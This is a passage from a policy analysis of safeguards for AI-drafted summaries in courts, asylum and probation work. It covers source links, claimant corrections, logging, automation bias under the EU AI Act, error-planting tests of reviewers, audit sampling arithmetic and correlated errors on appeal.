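CEPEJ recommends that AI systems for courts be able to show the specific source of every statement they generate. A judge who doubts a sentence can then open the page it came from and check for invented or distorted facts. This safeguard has some of the best evidence of any for drafts. Students in the Los Angeles trial worked faster and more accurately with a tool that linked its quotations, but the trial did not separate the effect of the links from that of the tool's recommendations.

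Most of the cost is in building the tool. The Home Office avoided that cost in its pilot by leaving out references, but this took up more of caseworkers' time.

Links lead from the summary to the transcript, so they cannot show what the summary omits. A tool could also mark every part of the transcript that the summary doesn't cite. The officers' visit to Mariam's sister would be marked, along with a good deal of routine conversation. Skimming the marked passages would take less time than rereading 50 pages. This is a design suggestion without evidence behind it, and the tool would miss an omission if the summary cited the right page but left out the important line.

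Reading the record is therefore still necessary. CEPEJ warns of a "bubble effect", where a judge impressed by the software stops consulting the underlying documents. A page full of links could encourage this, because a statement with a reference looks as though someone has already checked it.

### Letting the person correct the summary

The Home Office could send Mariam a translated summary and give her a fixed time to correct it before the caseworker relies on it. Daniel's probation officer could take a few minutes at the end of the interview to read the draft notes back to him and let him correct them.

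This safeguard addresses omissions more directly than any other, because the person reading the draft knows what she said. The case for it rests on reasoning, since none of the studies of drafts measured how many errors the people concerned would catch. CEPEJ supports the principle, calling for all parties to have equal access to AI output. Under the American guidelines that Schlegel helped write, judges should be especially careful when the parties cannot challenge AI-generated information, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Judges and AI*.

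Letting claimants correct the summary requires translation, causes some delay and takes time to deal with replies. It also carries a risk for the claimant, because a suspicious caseworker might think Mariam added the visit after reading the summary. The rules should therefore require staff to compare a correction with the transcript before drawing any conclusion from it. Staff should not treat a lack of corrections as agreement, since some claimants will correct nothing because they are ill, have no lawyer or assume that an official document must be right.

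People can correct an account of what they said more easily than other kinds of draft. Mariam could hardly tell whether a summary of the country notes was complete, but her lawyer might be able to.

### Keeping the prompt, the output and the edits

A log of the chatbot exchange would have shown the Esquel appeal judges whether the chatbot had tidied the trial judge's reasoning or supplied it. Colombia's Constitutional Court could examine a judge's use of a chatbot only because he had published the exchange.

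A useful record would contain the instruction, the documents given to the software, the model version, its full output, the official's changes, and when the official opened the draft and the source documents. The version matters because a supplier may withdraw a model before the appeal, after which nobody could repeat the request. CEPEJ asks for full traceability and points to an international standard under which organisations log data inputs, model decisions, errors and user interactions.

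Court cases show that missing records obstruct review, but not that keeping records improves decisions. Officials may still take more care if they expect someone to check the records. Edits are also ambiguous evidence of how carefully a judge reviewed a draft. A judge who changed nothing may have approved the draft without thinking, or may have given the software such full reasons that the draft needed no changes.

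Judges could reasonably object that a log exposes their private deliberations, and some might switch to a chatbot on their own phones to avoid being logged. A court could reduce both problems by sealing the log and opening it only when a party gives a specific reason, such as an important fact missing from the judgment. The parties would first need to know that the log exists. The law in Chubut would probably also have to change, because the top court there held that judges need not list the materials they used.

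### Time and freedom to disagree

Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi, a tool that predicts reoffending by prisoners in Catalonia. Officials see its assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. They reportedly disagreed with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rated high risk went on to reoffend. These figures suggest deference, though the disagreement rate also covers prisoners rated low risk, and officials may have had good reasons to agree with many of those ratings.

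Disagreeing with a draft takes longer than clicking "confirm" because the official has to find the evidence, write a different result and perhaps defend it to a manager. Beck and colleagues found that people corrected fewer errors when each correction took more work. An authority can reduce this burden by making a draft as easy to reject as to accept, and by not counting overrides against staff.

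Effective oversight also depends on what managers tell staff about the tool. The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026), in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, examined the risk tools that probation officers use when they advise courts. The training material described the tools as support only, but officers heard in an internal podcast that their judgment without OXREC, a tool that predicts reoffending, was no better than tossing a coin. Nobody had explained the tool well enough for them to recognise when its result was less reliable. Officers in this position are formally free to disagree with the tool but have little basis for doing so.

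Most of the evidence that workload and time pressure increase over-reliance comes from other kinds of work, so it is only suggestive for courts. Still, if the Home Office raised its caseworkers' targets because a summary saves 23 minutes, they would lose the time they could use to find what the summary left out.

### The AI Act's duty on automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations that develop high-risk AI systems ("providers") to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling overseers "to remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output, known as automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias (*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, 2025). Automation bias is also the only cognitive bias the Act mentions.

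Laux and Ruschemeier's main criticism is that the duty falls on the provider, which is the wrong party or at least only one of the two that should bear it. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer, here the court or ministry using the system, controls workload, training and accountability, which also affect automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that deployers must also deal with the causes they control. This reading is sensible, but it is not explicit in the Act, and the requirements will not apply to courts and asylum authorities until December 2027.

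A warning on the screen may have little effect on how people use the software. In Engel and Grgić-Hlača's study, the *Loomis* warnings did not change people's bail decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot comply with Article 14 just by adding a warning, because the article requires *effective* oversight. They also see a danger that providers will make people so suspicious of the software that they reject good advice.

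A breach would be hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single decision rarely reveals bias, because the official might have made the same mistake without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who would examine the training, the working conditions and the logs. If a caseworker had signed each of 200 refusals within two minutes of opening the summary, the time stamps would be good evidence that she was not checking them, though not of which refusals were wrong.

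Laux and Ruschemeier add that legal decisions have no correct answer outside the legal process against which to measure an official's errors. This is true of Daniel's sentence, but less of a problem for summaries. An expert can tell from the transcript that the summary omits the visit, without deciding whether Mariam is a refugee. An authority could therefore test whether its staff notice such omissions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing oversight this way might be the "gold standard", but because of the cost, they doubt that legislators will want to require it for every high-risk system.

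A ministry that complies with Article 14 and trains its staff well could still breach Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier read the SCHUFA ruling to mean that a breach can occur if the machine's output decides the result in practice.

### Measuring what reviewers miss

A court or ministry can easily count overrides, but the count measures only how often reviewers disagree with the software. To learn whether they disagree when they should, it needs cases in which it knows the software is wrong. Supervisors could plant errors in drafts for closed cases, mix those drafts with ordinary ones, and count how many of the errors reviewers catch. Agudo and colleagues ran a small version of this test by including a deliberately wrong verdict in their experiment. The results would be the kind of proof Green thinks agencies should provide before relying on human oversight.

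The number that matters is the share of errors that reviewers miss, because:

uncorrected errors = number of drafts × draft error rate × reviewer miss rate

In the Home Office pilot, specialists judged 9 per cent of summaries inaccurate or incomplete. At that rate, 1,000 summaries would include 90 faulty ones. If caseworkers missed 40 per cent of those, a figure chosen only for illustration, 36 would go undetected.

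| Situation | Faulty drafts per 1,000 | Share missed | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 | 40% | 36 |
| More careful reviewers | 90 | 20% | 18 |
| Better software | 45 | 40% | 18 |
| Better software, less careful reviewers | 45 | 80% | 36 |

Halving either rate halves the result. But as the last row shows, the gain from better software disappears if staff see fewer errors and become twice as likely to miss each one.

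An average miss rate can also hide where review is weakest. Suppose that 30 of the 90 faulty drafts contain an invented fact and 60 leave something out. If reviewers miss 10 per cent of the inventions and 55 per cent of the omissions, 3 inventions and 33 omissions get through, again a total of 36. Testing reviewers only on invented facts, such as false dates, would give a miss rate of 10 per cent and make review look much more reliable than it is.

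The formula leaves out mistakes that reviewers introduce. If they wrongly changed 2 per cent of the 910 correct drafts, they would create another 18 faulty ones. A good test therefore includes correct drafts too.

Small tests give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers miss errors. If they missed 20 of 50 planted errors, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 54 per cent. Planting many more errors would make the estimate more precise, but doing so in a short period could change the behaviour the test is meant to measure. In Raji and Liu's mathematical model, judges follow a tool less as they see it make more mistakes, which implies that staff who met a planted error every morning would become more suspicious than they are in normal work.

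Raji and Liu also model judges as following a tool more when they see it more often, but Noti and Chen observed the opposite. Until someone settles this with real officials, an authority should test its staff using the tool as often as they do in their actual work.

Secret tests take staff time and lose some goodwill, since few people like being tested without their knowledge. The planted errors must never reach a real decision, so it is safer to use closed cases. The judiciary should run any tests of judges itself, because a ministry that secretly graded judges would threaten their independence.

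### How many drafts to check

An authority also needs to know how often the drafts go wrong, which it can estimate by comparing a random sample of them with the original documents. The rarer a fault is, the larger the sample must be for the authority to expect to find it.

Suppose a fault occurs in 1 per cent of drafts. The chance that a single randomly chosen draft is free of it is 0.99, and the chance that *n* drafts are all free of it is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, the checker needs 0.99ⁿ to be no more than 0.05:

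n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one example of a fault that occurs in 1 per cent of drafts, the authority must check 299 drafts chosen at random. The 203 summaries that Home Office specialists checked would have given about an 87 per cent chance, if they were chosen at random. These figures assume that checkers recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they miss it 40 per cent of the time, the authority must check 498 drafts to have the same 95 per cent chance.

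A general random sample works badly for small groups. Claimants from one country might account for 2 per cent of drafts, and the software might misread a common phrase in their language, spoiling one in ten of their summaries. The fault would then affect 0.2 per cent of all drafts. A random sample of 299 drafts would include only about six of these claimants and would have about a 45 per cent chance of containing even one spoiled summary. The authority would need to check 1,497 drafts to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

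If it sampled that nationality separately, 29 drafts would be enough, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. It would need about 299 from that group to find a fault in only 1 per cent of the group's summaries, and if the group were very small it might check every one. One example shows that a fault exists, but estimating how common it is takes a larger sample.

Such checks are feasible. The pilot's figures imply that reviewing a transcript without a summary takes about 72 minutes, so 299 reviews would take roughly 360 hours, about as much time as the tool reportedly saves on 940 claims.

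### Independent audit and the power to suspend

The Dutch inspection shows that an outside body can find faults that years of ordinary human oversight have missed. Probation officers had to use the risk tools and consider the results in their advice, and the results also reached the courts. The Inspectorate discovered three faults in how the probation service had programmed OXREC, which had made incorrect predictions since 2018. It estimated from simulations that a correct version would have put about 21 per cent of people in a different risk category, usually a higher one.

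The faults in OXREC lasted a long time even though its method was public and fairly simple. Finding them required comparing the program with the published method. Defendants were unlikely to complain, because most of those affected had received scores that were too low. Officers could not detect the problem case by case, because a score one category too low looks normal.

This is strong evidence that an audit can find faults that individual reviewers miss, though it comes from a single tool. The Inspectorate did not examine whether the wrong scores had changed any advice or sentence. A language model would be harder to audit because no published formula defines a correct summary, so auditors would have to compare summaries with transcripts, using samples like those described above.

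Finding a fault helps only if somebody can act on it. The Inspectorate said the probation service should repair OXREC as soon as possible, or suspend it if repairs would take too long. The Inspectorate had not studied the effects of a suspension, which the probation service warned would be very damaging to its work. The service later took OXREC out of use, and the government hopes to bring it back once the improvements are complete.

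An organisation that can no longer work without a tool will find reasons to keep a faulty one. CEPEJ therefore wants courts to remain able to return to their previous systems, and to define in advance how they would withdraw an advanced tool. To keep that possible, staff would have to continue handling some cases without the tool, which is expensive. The authority should also decide in advance what error rate would trigger suspension, and leave the decision to suspend to someone whose targets do not depend on the time the tool saves.

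Suspension protects only future claimants. The authority would need the logs to find the people whom a faulty summary has already harmed, and would then have to reopen their cases. CEPEJ says the state should accept liability for harm that AI causes in the justice system, however complex the technology.

### When the appeal relies on the same summary

An appeal may catch little of what the caseworker missed if the tribunal relies on the same kind of summary. This is an inference from how the tools work, and the experiments, trials and official records discussed so far did not measure it.

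In the earlier example, 36 faulty drafts get past the caseworkers. Suppose that all 36 people appeal, and that tribunal judges who read the full evidence also miss 40 per cent of the faults. If their mistakes are independent of the caseworkers', about 14 faults get past both stages (36 × 0.40). If the judges read only a summary with the same omissions, they have no way of noticing what is missing, however careful or independent they are, and all 36 faults could get through.

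The two summaries may omit the same things, such as a short remark near the end of a long interview, even if different programs wrote them. Finding out how often this happens would require testing the programs on the same transcripts. The tribunal might also summarise the Home Office's refusal letter, and that summary would repeat the omission even if the tribunal's software worked perfectly.

Similar dependence can arise in sentencing. If the draft interview notes leave out Daniel's mother, the pre-sentence report and the judge's reasons may leave her out too. An appeal court would then find the reasons consistent with the report. Their agreement would look like confirmation, although both depend on the same notes.

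Claimants whom the Home Office wrongly grants asylum will not appeal, and some of those it wrongly refuses will lack the money, health or advice to do so. The number of successful appeals is therefore a poor measure of how well the summaries work.

To make the second check independent again, the tribunal judge would have to start with the transcript or recording before using a summary. The tribunal could also give Mariam the summary that the caseworker used and ask her at the hearing what it leaves out. Asking would take a minute and could reveal the gap even if neither official had noticed it.
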